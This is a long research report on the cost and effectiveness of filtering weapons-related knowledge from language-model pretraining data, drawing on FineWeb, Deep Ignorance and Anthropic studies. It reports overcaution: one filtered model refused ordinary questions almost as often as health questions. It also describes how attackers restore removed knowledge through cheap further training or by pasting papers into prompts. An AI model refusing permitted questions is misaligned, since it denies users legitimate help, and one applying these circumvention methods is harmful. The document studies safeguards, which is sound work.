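Transfer fees can also influence where a developer rents GPUs. Amazon's price for prepaid H100 time in the United States rose about 20% in July 2026, to $5.191 an hour, according to TradingPedia's *AWS Raises GPU Capacity Block Prices 20% for AI Workloads* (2026). Scoring FineWeb took 6,000 GPU-hours, so renting elsewhere at $4.50 would save about $4,100. But if the text were stored at Amazon, transferring it out would cost $3,800, nearly all the saving.

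People sometimes cite a much lower figure of $150 for one pass over the whole of Common Crawl. It comes from *Answers to Recent Community Questions*, a blog post from 16 November 2011 that Common Crawl has since marked obsolete. The collection then held about 40 terabytes of compressed files. Common Crawl assumed that 100 small rented machines could together read about 3 terabytes an hour, and allowed 16 hours to read 50 terabytes. That made 1,600 machine-hours at $0.085 each, or about $130, and storing and combining the results brought the total to $150.

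The same arithmetic gives about $250 for the raw pages of a current monthly crawl and $31,000 for the full archive. These sums cover little more than reading the files. Extracting the text takes much more work, and Hugging Face describes it as one of the most costly steps in making FineWeb. Its researchers suggest that teams with little money could reasonably use the ready-made text in the WET files instead. In their test on a 2019 crawl, the WET version had 254 billion tokens, about 25% more than the version they extracted themselves, but a model trained on it did much worse.

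Removing near-copies involves a similar compromise between computing resources and accuracy. The FineWeb team computed 112 numerical fingerprints for each document, whereas the team behind the earlier RefinedWeb dataset used 9,000. Using fewer fingerprints saves processing and storage, but the program misses more borderline cases. With 112 fingerprints, it recognises two documents that are 75% similar as near-copies 77% of the time, and two that are 85% similar 98.8% of the time.

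### How FineWeb's makers chose their filters

The FineWeb team could not tell by reading the text which of dozens of possible filters would help, so they tested them with ablation runs. For each version of the dataset, they trained two models of about 1.8 billion parameters on different random samples, averaged the models' scores on standard tests, and compared the average with the previous version's.

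Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, described the compute used for FineWeb in a LinkedIn post preserved in Veille Omega's *2024-04-23 Huggingface a utilisé 120k heures de GPU pour publier FineWeb* (2024). The team used about 120,000 GPU-hours to train about 200 models on 28 billion tokens each and 15 on 350 billion tokens each. A short run took about five hours on 64 H100s, and a long one took about two and a half days. At 320 GPU-hours per short run and 3,840 per long run, the total is 121,600, which is consistent with Wolf's figure.

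The $500,000 figure comes from Saplin's blog post *FineWeb 45TB Dataset*, which multiplied the 120,000 hours by $4 an hour to get $480,000. Wolf did not give a price. The cost would be $540,000 at $4.50 an hour and about $620,000 at Amazon's July 2026 price.

The makers later gave different counts. In their June 2024 paper, Penedo and colleagues report training over 70 models in an estimated 80,000 H100-hours. In its own report, Hugging Face also describes training 192 models, two for each crawl, to see which crawls produced the best text, which took over 60,000 GPU-hours. The paper's total may leave out that experiment and Wolf's may include most of it, but none of the three accounts explains the difference. For a developer who only wants to choose filters, 80,000 hours is probably the better guide.

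The team also reports that scoring the same 15 trillion tokens for educational quality took 6,000 GPU-hours, so the comparisons took 13 to 20 times as much compute as the scoring. However, the scoring was for FineWeb-Edu, while Wolf was describing how the team built FineWeb itself, including its rules for removing duplicates. To choose a threshold for FineWeb-Edu, the team trained models on only 8 billion tokens each, then confirmed the choice with a model trained on 350 billion, which would have taken about 3,840 GPU-hours at the speed Wolf gives. Testing a single classifier on an otherwise finished corpus may therefore take about as much compute as running it. The much higher ratio applies to a team that designs the whole cleaning process.

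The team first assumed that removing more duplicates would always help, so they removed every document that had a near-copy in any of the 96 crawls. This cut the corpus to 4 trillion tokens but hardly improved the models. In one crawl from 2013, this removed about 90% of the text, and a model trained on a sample of the removed text did better than one trained on what remained. The team looked through the remaining text and found more advertisements and keyword lists. They got better results by removing duplicates within each crawl separately, which left 20 trillion tokens.

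They also drew up 17 candidate rules by comparing statistics, such as the share of lines ending in punctuation, between good and bad text. After training models on the filtered text, they kept three of the rules.

Wolf wrote that crawls from 2022 and 2023 produced worse models because Common Crawl had started to exclude more adult websites. If so, removing one kind of objectionable page made models worse at unrelated tasks, which is a concern for safety filters. But Hugging Face later reported that the team had investigated several possible causes of the differences between crawls and found no conclusive explanation. Wolf's account is therefore a guess, and testing it would take more training runs.

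Other research teams have faced similar costs. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports experiments that took more than 20,000 hours on H200s, which are faster than H100s, with models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters. Even at the H100 price of $4.50 an hour, that would cost more than $90,000.

### How Anthropic compared safety filters

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar comparison for their weapons filter. They tried six classification methods, which fall into five kinds.

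| Kind of classifier | How it scores a document | Model behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Learns from labelled examples of harmful and harmless text | A small language model |
| Prompted | Follows a written description of prohibited content, which the researchers call a constitution | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Holdout loss | Checks whether a model specialised in weapons content predicts the text much better than an ordinary model does | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
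| fastText | Looks at words and pairs of words | None |
| Named entities | Measures how densely names from a list of worrying terms occur | None |

The researchers had no labelled documents to test these on, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. It wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. A version of the model without the usual training to refuse wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a set of expert-written questions on weapons-related knowledge.

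The prompted classifier had the highest F1 score on these documents, 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took too much compute to run over the whole corpus, so the researchers used the fine-tuned classifier instead. They also tried combining it with a second classifier, either the prompted classifier as a second step or one that flagged documents by named entities in parallel.

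To compare the three filters, they trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They drew the filtered text from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples. Otherwise the filtered model might have done worse simply because it had less training data.

Adding the named entities made no consistent difference. Adding the prompted classifier made the filter useless. With this combination, the model's score on weapons-related questions rose slightly. The rise may be due to chance, since two models trained on different samples will differ a little, but a working filter should have lowered the score, as the fine-tuned classifier did on its own.

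Besides the mismatch between synthetic and real documents, Chen and colleagues suggest that harm may be hard to define in written instructions, whereas a classifier can learn subtler distinctions from examples. A model's synthetic answer to an exam question is a tidy passage on one subject, but a useful paragraph on the web may be buried in a long argument or a badly scanned manual. The order of the steps could matter too. If the second step only reviewed documents the first had flagged, it could only put documents back into the corpus, and a few mistakes on the most informative ones could undo much of the first step's filtering.

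The researchers also read samples of the flagged text and found that it matched what they wanted to remove. Checks like this can reveal harmless documents flagged by mistake, but not dangerous documents the filter missed. Measuring those directly would take a lot of reading. In the invented example from earlier, one web page in a thousand is dangerous, so experts would have to read about 100,000 random pages to find 100 dangerous ones. At two minutes a page and $100 an hour, that would cost about $330,000. Training a model on the filtered text avoids this reading, because the model's answers depend on everything the filter let through. Its answers also reflect how much each document teaches, whereas an F1 score counts all dangerous documents equally.

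Filtering with the fine-tuned classifier, at the threshold the researchers chose, lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. The unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance and the filtered one 5.8, which the researchers describe as a 33% reduction. Each accuracy has a stated uncertainty of 0.4 points, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 39%. The researchers found no significant drop on their tests of prose, code, mathematics, natural science and general knowledge, though the mathematics results were noisy.

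The drop of 2.9 points is modest, partly because the unfiltered model scored low to begin with. Chen and colleagues describe the models only as medium-sized and do not say what the experiments cost.

### How much training a safety test needs

O'Brien and colleagues report that all the pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance* came under a single computing contract worth $476,000. At $4.50 an hour, that would buy about 106,000 GPU-hours, or nearly seven complete training runs. At the January 2026 H100 price of just under $2 an hour, it would buy about fifteen runs.

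The contract paid for the choice of a filter, the unfiltered baseline and two models trained on deliberately corrupted biology texts. It didn't cover some of the work on the filter, because the team developed its filters on GPUs donated by the cloud company CoreWeave. The researchers used a separate cluster for the experiments in which they tried to restore the missing knowledge.

The researchers trained models with all four combinations of filters, applying either the strict, blocklist-only filter or the two-stage filter to the main corpus, and either one to the annealing text. The unfiltered model averaged 39.7% on two tests of weapons-related biology, and the filtered models averaged between 29.9% and 31.0%. The four combinations therefore worked about equally well on this measure, and the differences between them may be chance. A developer who compared only how much text each filter removed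 would have expected the strict one to do more clearly better.

The smallest useful test compares one filtered model with one unfiltered model. For models like those O'Brien and colleagues trained, the pair would take 31,000 GPU-hours and cost about $140,000, 11 times as much as the filtering run. If a developer already planned to train a filtered model, the test would add only the cost of the unfiltered one.

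The FineWeb team's short runs took 320 GPU-hours each, but runs that short may not show whether a safety filter works. A small model trained on little text may score close to chance on questions about weapons, whether or not anyone filtered its data. O'Brien and colleagues trained their baseline until it reached 50% on the WMDP biology questions, and a run of that length takes 49 times as many GPU-hours as one of FineWeb's short runs. A developer could probably save compute by testing on an easier, harmless subject first, but would still need at least one larger run to check the dangerous subject.

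The exam questions also need checking. O'Brien and colleagues gave three language models only the answer choices for the WMDP biology questions. The models still picked the right answer 50% to 55% of the time, because wrong answers often looked wrong on their own. All three got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right, so the researchers removed these and used the remaining 868 as a harder test. The unfiltered model scored 73% on the removed questions and 43% on the rest. Test-taking skill can therefore be mistaken for dangerous knowledge, and a team that spends $140,000 on a pair of models needs to account for this before drawing strong conclusions from their scores.

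### Costs that come back

A developer can use a finished filter for several models, but has to redo parts of the work as the web and the list of dangers change.

New crawls are the cheapest part. At about 1,000 tokens per page, an encoder like FineWeb-Edu's could score all the pages that Paris and colleagues count in the August 2026 crawl for around $3,900, or only those from new addresses for about $1,300. Keeping the raw pages of each new crawl would raise the monthly storage bill by another $2,000 each month.

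The classifier may also get worse as the web changes. Hugging Face's researchers counted words and phrases that ChatGPT tends to overuse, such as "delve", and found that they became much more common in crawls made after early 2023. A classifier trained on older pages has had few examples of such text. Someone would have to label a fresh sample periodically to check whether it still works.

Filtering for a new hazard costs more, because it needs its own examples, classifier and exam questions. O'Brien and colleagues could borrow labelled papers and questions from WMDP, whose datasets and tests also cover chemistry and cybersecurity and, they report, cost over $200,000 to make. A developer worried about radiological weapons could not borrow as much. The blocklist of biology terms also needs updating. It contains a name for the virus that causes COVID-19, which nobody could have listed in 2018.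 Once the list changes, the developer has to filter the old text again, and models already trained on that text keep whatever they learned.

FineWeb and the web text that O'Brien and colleagues used are both in English, and an English blocklist will miss most of the same information in Russian or Chinese. For each language, a developer would need suitable terms, labelled examples and people able to check them. A language model could cheaply produce many of the examples by translation, but these would not show how people write about the subject in those languages. Even identifying the language of a web page takes continuing effort. Common Crawl and its partners released a test for this in 2026 that covers 109 languages, and Common Crawl has asked native speakers to help review its lists of websites.

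Expert labels are expensive, so most projects use few of them and have language models supply the rest. Only about 37% of the documents that O'Brien and colleagues used to train their classifier were scientific papers labelled by WMDP's makers. The rest were split roughly equally between rewritten papers and web documents labelled by Llama 3.3. Some of the labels on the scientific papers also relied partly on a keyword search rather than expert judgement, because WMDP's makers used one to keep dangerous topics out of the harmless set.

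FineWeb-Edu's classifier had an F1 score of 0.82, which measures its agreement with Llama 3. If Llama 3 misjudges a certain kind of page, the classifier can copy the mistake and have it counted as correct. This does little harm when the filter is for educational quality, but for weapons knowledge a developer would want specialists to check at least some of the web documents, and to repeat the check whenever the definition of dangerous text changes.

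### Staff time

There appear to be no published figures for how many people it takes to build and maintain a safety filter, or how long the work takes. Author lists give only a rough idea of team size, because many of the people listed will have worked on other things at the same time. The FineWeb paper has eight authors, *Deep Ignorance* has ten and Anthropic's study has eleven. For *Deep Ignorance*, one person led both the pretraining and the filtering, another led the experiments on attacks and other safeguards, and the rest provided support or advice.

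Without real figures, a developer can only make assumptions about the engineering cost. Two engineers, at a full cost of $300,000 a year each, would cost $300,000 for six months. That is more than ten times the $27,000 cost of scoring FineWeb at $4.50 an hour, and about twice the cost of training a pair of test models like O'Brien and colleagues'. Published code shortens the job. Hugging Face released the scripts for FineWeb and datatrove, the software it used to process the crawls on thousands of processor cores. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtering code but, as a precaution, not the text their filter removed, so another team can't start from those examples.

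## What is lost when dangerous text is removed, and what is gained

Lost knowledge may be a larger drawback of a safety filter than its financial cost. When a filter removes a harmless document by mistake (a false positive), the model may never learn the useful information in it. The model loses very little if thousands of other pages explain the same thing, but it loses more if the document was one of the few to describe a rare disease.

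### Why most of the removed text is harmless

Suppose that a fraction p of the documents in a corpus are dangerous, and that a filter with recall r removes a fraction s of all documents. Then

precision = r × p / s.

After running the filter, a developer knows s exactly and can estimate r from test documents. Only p remains a guess.

The two-stage filter that O'Brien and colleagues built, with its threshold at 0.5, removed 0.94% of the main corpus, or about 3.9 million of 410 million documents. If one document in a thousand is dangerous, the corpus contains 410,000 dangerous documents. Even if the filter caught all of them, its precision would be only 11%, because the other 3.4 million documents it removed would be harmless. Those 3.4 million would be less than 1% of the harmless documents in the corpus.

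The blocklist alone would do much worse. It flagged 8.42% of the documents, so if one document in a thousand were dangerous, its precision at a recall of 98% would be 1.2%, and it would remove 85 harmless documents for every dangerous one. If one in a hundred were dangerous, its precision would still be only 12%. It reached 44% on the researchers' test set because more than a third of those documents were about the unwanted subjects.

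O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure precision on the corpus itself, which would have taken a lot of labelling. They read a random sample of what the two-stage filter removed from the annealing text at its usual, much lower threshold, and concluded that their filters probably produce many false positives. The sample included a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that ended early because of COVID-19, a news report on oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. A model could do without these, but the filter also removed a paper on patients with hepatitis B, a report on the rejection of transplanted lungs, and an encyclopedia article on combining antibiotics to treat resistant infections.

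An experiment in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the documents missed at a higher threshold could matter a lot. The researchers trained models on general text plus small amounts of text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language. In one test they labelled only half the training data, so the filter left the unlabelled specialist text in place. The filtered models were about as good at the unwanted subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training. A filter that misses half the dangerous text may therefore achieve very little, which gives developers a reason to set the threshold low and accept the false positives.

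### How filtering changed test scores

O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on weapons-related biology in two ways. The first test used the 868 multiple-choice questions that remained after they removed those that models could guess. In the second, they calculated how likely the model was to continue the question with each of the four answers, without showing it the options together, and counted the most likely answer as its choice. Random guessing would score 25% on either test.

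| Filter on the main corpus | Filter on the annealing text | Weapons-related, multiple choice | Weapons-related, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Two-stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
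| Two-stage | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. On the multiple-choice questions, filtering removed only a third to a half of the unfiltered model's 18-point lead over guessing. To test whether the filtered models were less used to such questions, the researchers trained one filtered model and the unfiltered model on about 36 million tokens of other multiple-choice questions. Both scores rose by about two points, so a lack of practice does not explain the gap.

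General scores changed little. Using the blocklist on all the training text lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, while using the two-stage filter on the annealing text and the blocklist on the rest lowered it by 0.1. In the annealing text, the researchers replaced removed documents with ones that the blocklist flagged but the classifier cleared, to keep the amount of science about the same. This may have protected the score.

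These results can't rule out a loss of specialist knowledge. Only four of MMLU's 57 subjects are in biology, genetics or virology, and a model that scores 45% on the whole exam probably never had much advanced knowledge to lose. The scores are also noisy. One filtered model scored seven points higher than the unfiltered one at guessing the last word of a passage, and removing virology probably didn't cause that. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may affect models in ways that standard tests don't detect.

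### Restoring the missing knowledge

To test how easily an attacker could restore the missing knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on the weapons-related papers from WMDP, going through the papers twice over 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within a few hundred steps.

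The filtered models also still lacked the dangerous knowledge after the researchers trained them further on Wikipedia articles, as a company might train a model on its own documents. But circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on dangerous subjects, quickly stopped working under the same training.

The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 training steps isn't many in absolute terms. Someone able to run a hundred steps can usually run thousands. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter would cost less than $100, but they base this on the same attack, which didn't fully restore the missing knowledge. At their prices, ten times as much training would still cost only about $500. O'Brien and colleagues expect that the hardest part for an attacker would be finding good text to train on.

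Filtering gave little protection when the prompt contained the missing information. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of WMDP papers. When they supplied the abstract with the question, filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Models with circuit breaking resisted this attack, whether or not their data had also been filtered. But no model resisted an attacker who both trained it further and supplied the abstract.

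A model connected to a search engine could find such abstracts. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search engine without the model, so the model might add little. This argument is more reassuring for a weak model than for one that can explain a technical paper to someone who wouldn't otherwise understand it.

### Medicine as a stand-in for weapons

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge, a stand-in for knowledge of weapons, while preserving knowledge of biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering either whole documents or individual tokens. One version of token filtering, called removal, replaced each medical token with a blank marker. Another, called loss masking, left the medical tokens in the model's input but did not train the model to predict them.

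The researchers expressed the effect as a compute slowdown. They measured how well a filtered model predicted medical text, then estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match it. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, removing documents gave a slowdown of about 30 times, and removing tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000 times. The token-filtered model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute.

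The figure of 7,000 is probably rough. If the amount of training text grew in proportion to model size, as is usual in such experiments, the largest model took only about 870 times as much computation to train as the smallest. The estimate would then depend on extending the trend below the smallest model.

The filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When the models answered health questions in their own words, a language model judged the token-filtered model's answers correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Removing whole documents had a milder effect than filtering tokens.

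Removing tokens also did less damage to neighbouring knowledge than removing whole documents. An article about genetically modified sweet potatoes might mention a hepatitis B vaccine in one sentence, and a token filter can cut those words and keep the text about agriculture. Rathi and Radford compared the two methods at many thresholds, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering consistently did less harm to ability in biology. It still lowered scores on biology questions slightly, and stricter thresholds made the models worse at everything.

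Filtering whole documents may also make it harder to teach the finished model when to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Models trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, but did not refuse noticeably more ordinary questions.

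Glarou and Jaggi measured the damage to neighbouring subjects in another set of medical experiments. They removed the most medical documents, amounting to 20% of the corpus's tokens, then measured the models' error on exam questions, which is higher when a model gives the correct answer a lower probability. For a model with about a billion parameters, this error rose by 1.27 on medical questions, 0.44 on biology and 0.03 on general subjects. The increase for biology, which the researchers wanted to keep, was about a third of the increase for medicine. A weapons filter would usually remove far less than a fifth of the corpus, but it is likely to damage knowledge of virology in a similar way because virology overlaps so much with the target.

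The missing medical knowledge was easy to restore, at least by one measure. After training on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a book, Glarou and Jaggi's filtered billion-parameter model predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. Part of this gain may have come from learning their style, so the result is hard to compare with that of O'Brien and colleagues, who used 305 million tokens in their attack and tested answers to questions.

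Glarou and Jaggi made the knowledge harder to restore by adding, after every 50 ordinary training steps, one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Restoring the model's predictions then took about 20 times as much training, or 2.1 million tokens, and the change did little further damage to the model's ability in biology. But at the speed Maiwald and colleagues assume, an H100 could train a model of this size on 2.1 million tokens in less than a minute, so the attacker's computing bill would still be negligible.

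O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on deliberately false versions of the weapons-related papers, hoping to confuse the models further. This often raised their scores on weapons-related questions instead, perhaps because even false biology made them more familiar with the subject.

### Protein models and the effect of size

Maiwald and colleagues studied filtering in protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of words. Biologists use these models to predict how mutations affect a protein, but someone might misuse them to design a more dangerous virus. Maiwald's team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

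Making a model larger normally improves its predictions. When the researchers removed viral proteins from the training data, the largest model gained only 36% of the usual improvement at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but 99% of the usual improvement for other proteins. Most of the damage was to predictions about retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The filter had almost no effect on predictions for influenza's family.

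The lack of collateral damage is encouraging, but protein databases usually record which organism a sequence comes from. Web pages have no such label, so developers have to filter them with a classifier that makes mistakes.

Removing more data also brought diminishing returns. For the 650-million-parameter model, the narrowest filter removed 0.11% of the database entries and the broadest removed 4.8%. The broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries, but the resulting increase in the model's error on viral proteins was only 1.6 times as large.

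Training the models on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost ability. For the largest model, this took at most 20 H100-hours and cost less than $80. Viral sequences are mostly public, so an attacker could easily find the data. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that controlling access to such data, or to the models themselves, may also be necessary.

Filtering had a greater effect on larger models in this study, as it did in Rathi and Radford's. Roland and colleagues found the same in language models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As model size increased, the gap between their filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects but stayed small on everything else. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger ones also learn details found only in specialist text. However, they trained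 only one model per method at 2 billion parameters and above, so their results for those sizes are less certain.

The trend may not continue, since all these models are far smaller than the best current ones. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. It might also work out missing facts from general science. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this among the field's unanswered questions, along with whether filtering can separate skills as closely related as attacking and defending computer systems. Maiwald and colleagues' models did not readily work out the features of one viral family from others, but these were protein models, which can't reason from a textbook to a conclusion as a language model might.

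### Why Anthropic chose other safeguards

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, gave a less favourable account of filtering in a 2026 post on X. He acknowledged that if a model knew little about dangerous subjects, Anthropic would have less reason to worry about people stealing it or using jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals.

When Anthropic removed only text directly related to chemical and biological weapons, the effect on its models' abilities in those areas was relatively small. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought more research could improve them, but that this would probably mean removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry. The models would then be much less useful to scientists, and he wasn't sure the reduction in risk would be worth it.

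Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models use tools to do their own research. Anthropic instead screens prompts and answers with classifiers, which it can update when someone finds a new jailbreak. Wei thought the balance might be different for other dangers, especially where the removed text has few legitimate uses.

He gave no figures, so it is hard to judge how small the effect was. His account is at least consistent with the experiment by Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, in which filtering lowered accuracy on weapons-related questions by only 2.9 points. A commenter in an online discussion of Wei's post added that Anthropic had filtered some weapons-related text from the training data for Claude Opus 4. According to the commenter, the company hoped to keep the model's abilities below the level at which it requires stricter safeguards, but could not confirm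 that it had succeeded.

Kyle O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, replied that people should see more evidence before deciding for or against filtering. He asked whether Anthropic had run full experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, and whether it had used a simple blocklist or something more careful. He also asked whether it had tested models with exam questions or with realistic tasks designed by experts.

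O'Brien particularly wanted to know whether Anthropic had replaced the removed text with harmless text on related subjects. In his project, adding more general biology had made up for most of the harmless knowledge lost to filtering. He also noted that his team's filtered models did not do notably worse on MMLU's biology questions, which suggested to him that a model could keep college-level biology while losing knowledge that is more dangerous.

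O'Brien and Wei judged filtering by different standards. O'Brien and colleagues showed that filtering can make a 7-billion-parameter model without search tools much worse at answering certain questions, but this does not give Wei the assurance he wanted, that a far more capable model with search tools would be of no real help to someone making a weapon.

Another participant in the discussion argued that a developer who gives a model search tools needs a way to stop the model from finding dangerous information with them, and that any safeguard good enough to do this would make filtering unnecessary. This argument has some force for closed models, whose developers can monitor every request, but less for open-weight models, whose users can remove the monitoring.

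### Two models from one base

O'Brien also proposed a way to avoid some of the loss to science. A developer would train one base model on filtered text and then make two models from it. The first would go through the usual final training and serve more than 99% of users. The developer would train the second further on the removed text and offer it only to people who had registered in advance, such as biologists. O'Brien guessed that the first model might still be useful up to about the first year of a PhD.

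The extra training could be fairly cheap. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist passed on about 98 billion tokens, going by their FLOP estimates, or 18% of all the text they used. Training the second model on all of it would add about 18% to the cost of training, or some $12,500 on top of $70,000. If the developer mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text to preserve the model's earlier learning, the extra cost would be about $25,000. A more precise filter would remove less text, which would lower both costs. The second model would also need its own final training and safety tests.

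Roland and colleagues' experiments suggest this could work. They trained a base model without the specialist text, then made versions of it by training it further on one specialist subject at a time, mixed with ordinary text. These did about as well as models trained from scratch on the same subjects. Making five kinds of model this way took a fifth of the computing needed for five separate training runs. But each subject had only about 40 million tokens of text, and the researchers didn't test whether the results would hold after the final training that turns a base model into a chatbot.

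Running a separate model for a few users can also be inefficient, because its processors may sit idle much of the time. Roland and colleagues propose putting knowledge of each specialist subject in its own small module within a single model. The developer could switch a module on for approved users, or delete it before publishing the model's parameters. In their half-labelled experiment, deleting a module also removed unwanted knowledge better than filtering did, because the modules had absorbed much of what the model learned from unlabelled specialist text.

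Filtered models can still use dangerous information in their prompts, which allows another option. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give trusted users' models access to a database of the removed material, while other users would get the same model without the database. This would avoid training a second model, though reading a few papers in a prompt may be less useful than having learned the whole field.

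All these arrangements depend on the developer deciding correctly whom to trust. They also leave a more dangerous model or database that someone could steal.

### Which costs matter most

For a closed model, the main drawback of filtering is probably the lost knowledge. Filtering the text takes little computing compared with training a large model, but scientists may pay for exactly the biology and chemistry that a broad filter removes. The developer can also control access and screen requests, so filtering has to improve on those safeguards. Not every developer has reached Anthropic's conclusion. OpenAI filtered weapons-related text for GPT-4o, a closed model, and used the same filters for its open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). OpenAI has not published how much text those filters removed or how well they worked.

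For an open-weight model, missing dangerous text is worse than losing harmless text. A vaccine laboratory can later train the model on the biology it needs, though an attacker can do the same. But the developer can't recall a published model after discovering that it has learned dangerous material. This favours a low threshold for removing text and careful testing, even though the testing can cost far more than the filtering.

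Even a well-tested filter leaves considerable risk in an open-weight model, because attackers can supply the missing information through further training or in a prompt. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien worries that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve". He wants open-weight developers to invest in safeguards that also stop a model from reasoning about dangerous material in its prompt.

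## The argument for filtering once and sharing the result

A developer who wants to keep weapons knowledge out of a model has to find examples of it, train a classifier, run the classifier over the text and test whether this worked. Ten developers working separately do all of this ten times. People who favour a shared filtered crawl want one organisation to do it once and let everyone use the result. Their argument has four premises:

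1. Developers start from the same text.
2. They want to remove the same things from it.
3. Any number of developers can use a filtered copy without using it up.
4. The saving exceeds the cost of checking the copy and adapting it.

Filtering separately would be wasteful if all of these claims were fully true, but each is only partly true. How much sharing saves depends heavily on whether developers will rely on someone else's tests.

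### A common starting text

Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation study that found at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its archive. More than 80% of GPT-3's training tokens came from the archive. A dangerous page in the archive could therefore end up in the training data of many models.

But developers who use the same archive don't necessarily use the same text. Google built C4 from a single crawl, while others combine a hundred. They also extract the text from web pages in different ways. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on Common Crawl's ready-made WET files and on text extracted by two free programs, resiliparse and trafilatura. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, the models scored 20.7 with the WET files, 24.1 with resiliparse and 24.5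 with trafilatura. Resiliparse was also eight times faster than trafilatura. Developers could therefore probably agree on one good extraction program without making their models much worse.

A harder problem is that a filtered copy of Common Crawl doesn't cover text from other sources. Academic PDFs made up 13.6% of Olmo 3's corpus, and the largest companies run their own crawlers. Common Crawl may also be losing access to some of the best websites. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, an account of an investigation by The Atlantic, reports that more of the 1,000 most popular websites now block Common Crawl's crawler than any other crawler. A developer who licenses text from those sites has to filter it separately, so they need a classifier even if somebody else has already filtered Common Crawl.

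### Agreement on what to remove

*Is there a safe version of the common crawl* suggests removing text about AI misalignment, and also text about consciousness to see whether models would come up with the idea on their own. Few commercial developers would want to train on a crawl filtered this way.

Developers also disagree about how much biology to remove. Makers of open-weight models are likely to prefer a lower threshold than makers of closed ones, but an organisation that publishes a single filtered version would have to choose one threshold for both.

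The shared crawl could instead remove only text that nobody wants to keep, such as instructions for making a pathogen more deadly, and leave developers to remove more if they wish. Nearly every weapons filter covers biology, so developers could probably agree on some of this text. But Jerry Wei reports that Anthropic's narrower filtering had a relatively small effect, which suggests that removing the text developers can most easily agree on may achieve the least.

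Common Crawl is unlikely to filter its own archive. Its director, Skrenta, writes in *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) that the dataset should be representative of the open web. Common Crawl's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) also explains that nobody can edit the archive's files after publication without breaking their integrity. A filtered crawl would therefore have to be a second copy, and the unfiltered original would still be available.

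### A copy that nobody uses up

Economists call a dataset a non-rival good because one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Most of a dataset's cost is fixed, meaning it stays the same however many people use the dataset. The marginal cost, or the extra cost of serving one more user, is much smaller, so the cost per user falls as more people use the dataset.

Essential AI ran 512 processors for about a week to label 24 trillion tokens by subject and quality. In *Essential-Web v1.0*, the company says it expects this one-off cost to be spread over many users as others build on the labels. At the rough MI300X price given earlier, $5.45 an hour, the run's 90,000 GPU-hours would cost about $490,000, or $4,900 each if a hundred users shared it.

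Building FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, involved running a 118-million-parameter classifier over 7.1 billion documents. Essential AI used its labels to select documents about mathematics first, so it had to run the same classifier over only 116 million. If the classifier runs as fast as FineWeb-Edu's and documents average 1,000 tokens, this reduces the scoring cost from about $12,800 to $200. At that saving, it would take about 39 such projects to recover the $490,000 that the labels cost.

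Computing may be the smaller part of the saving, since Essential AI estimates that its labels cut the work of assembling such a collection from weeks or months to hours or days. But after further training on Essential AI's version, a model solved only 22.4% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 26.4% after training on FineMath.

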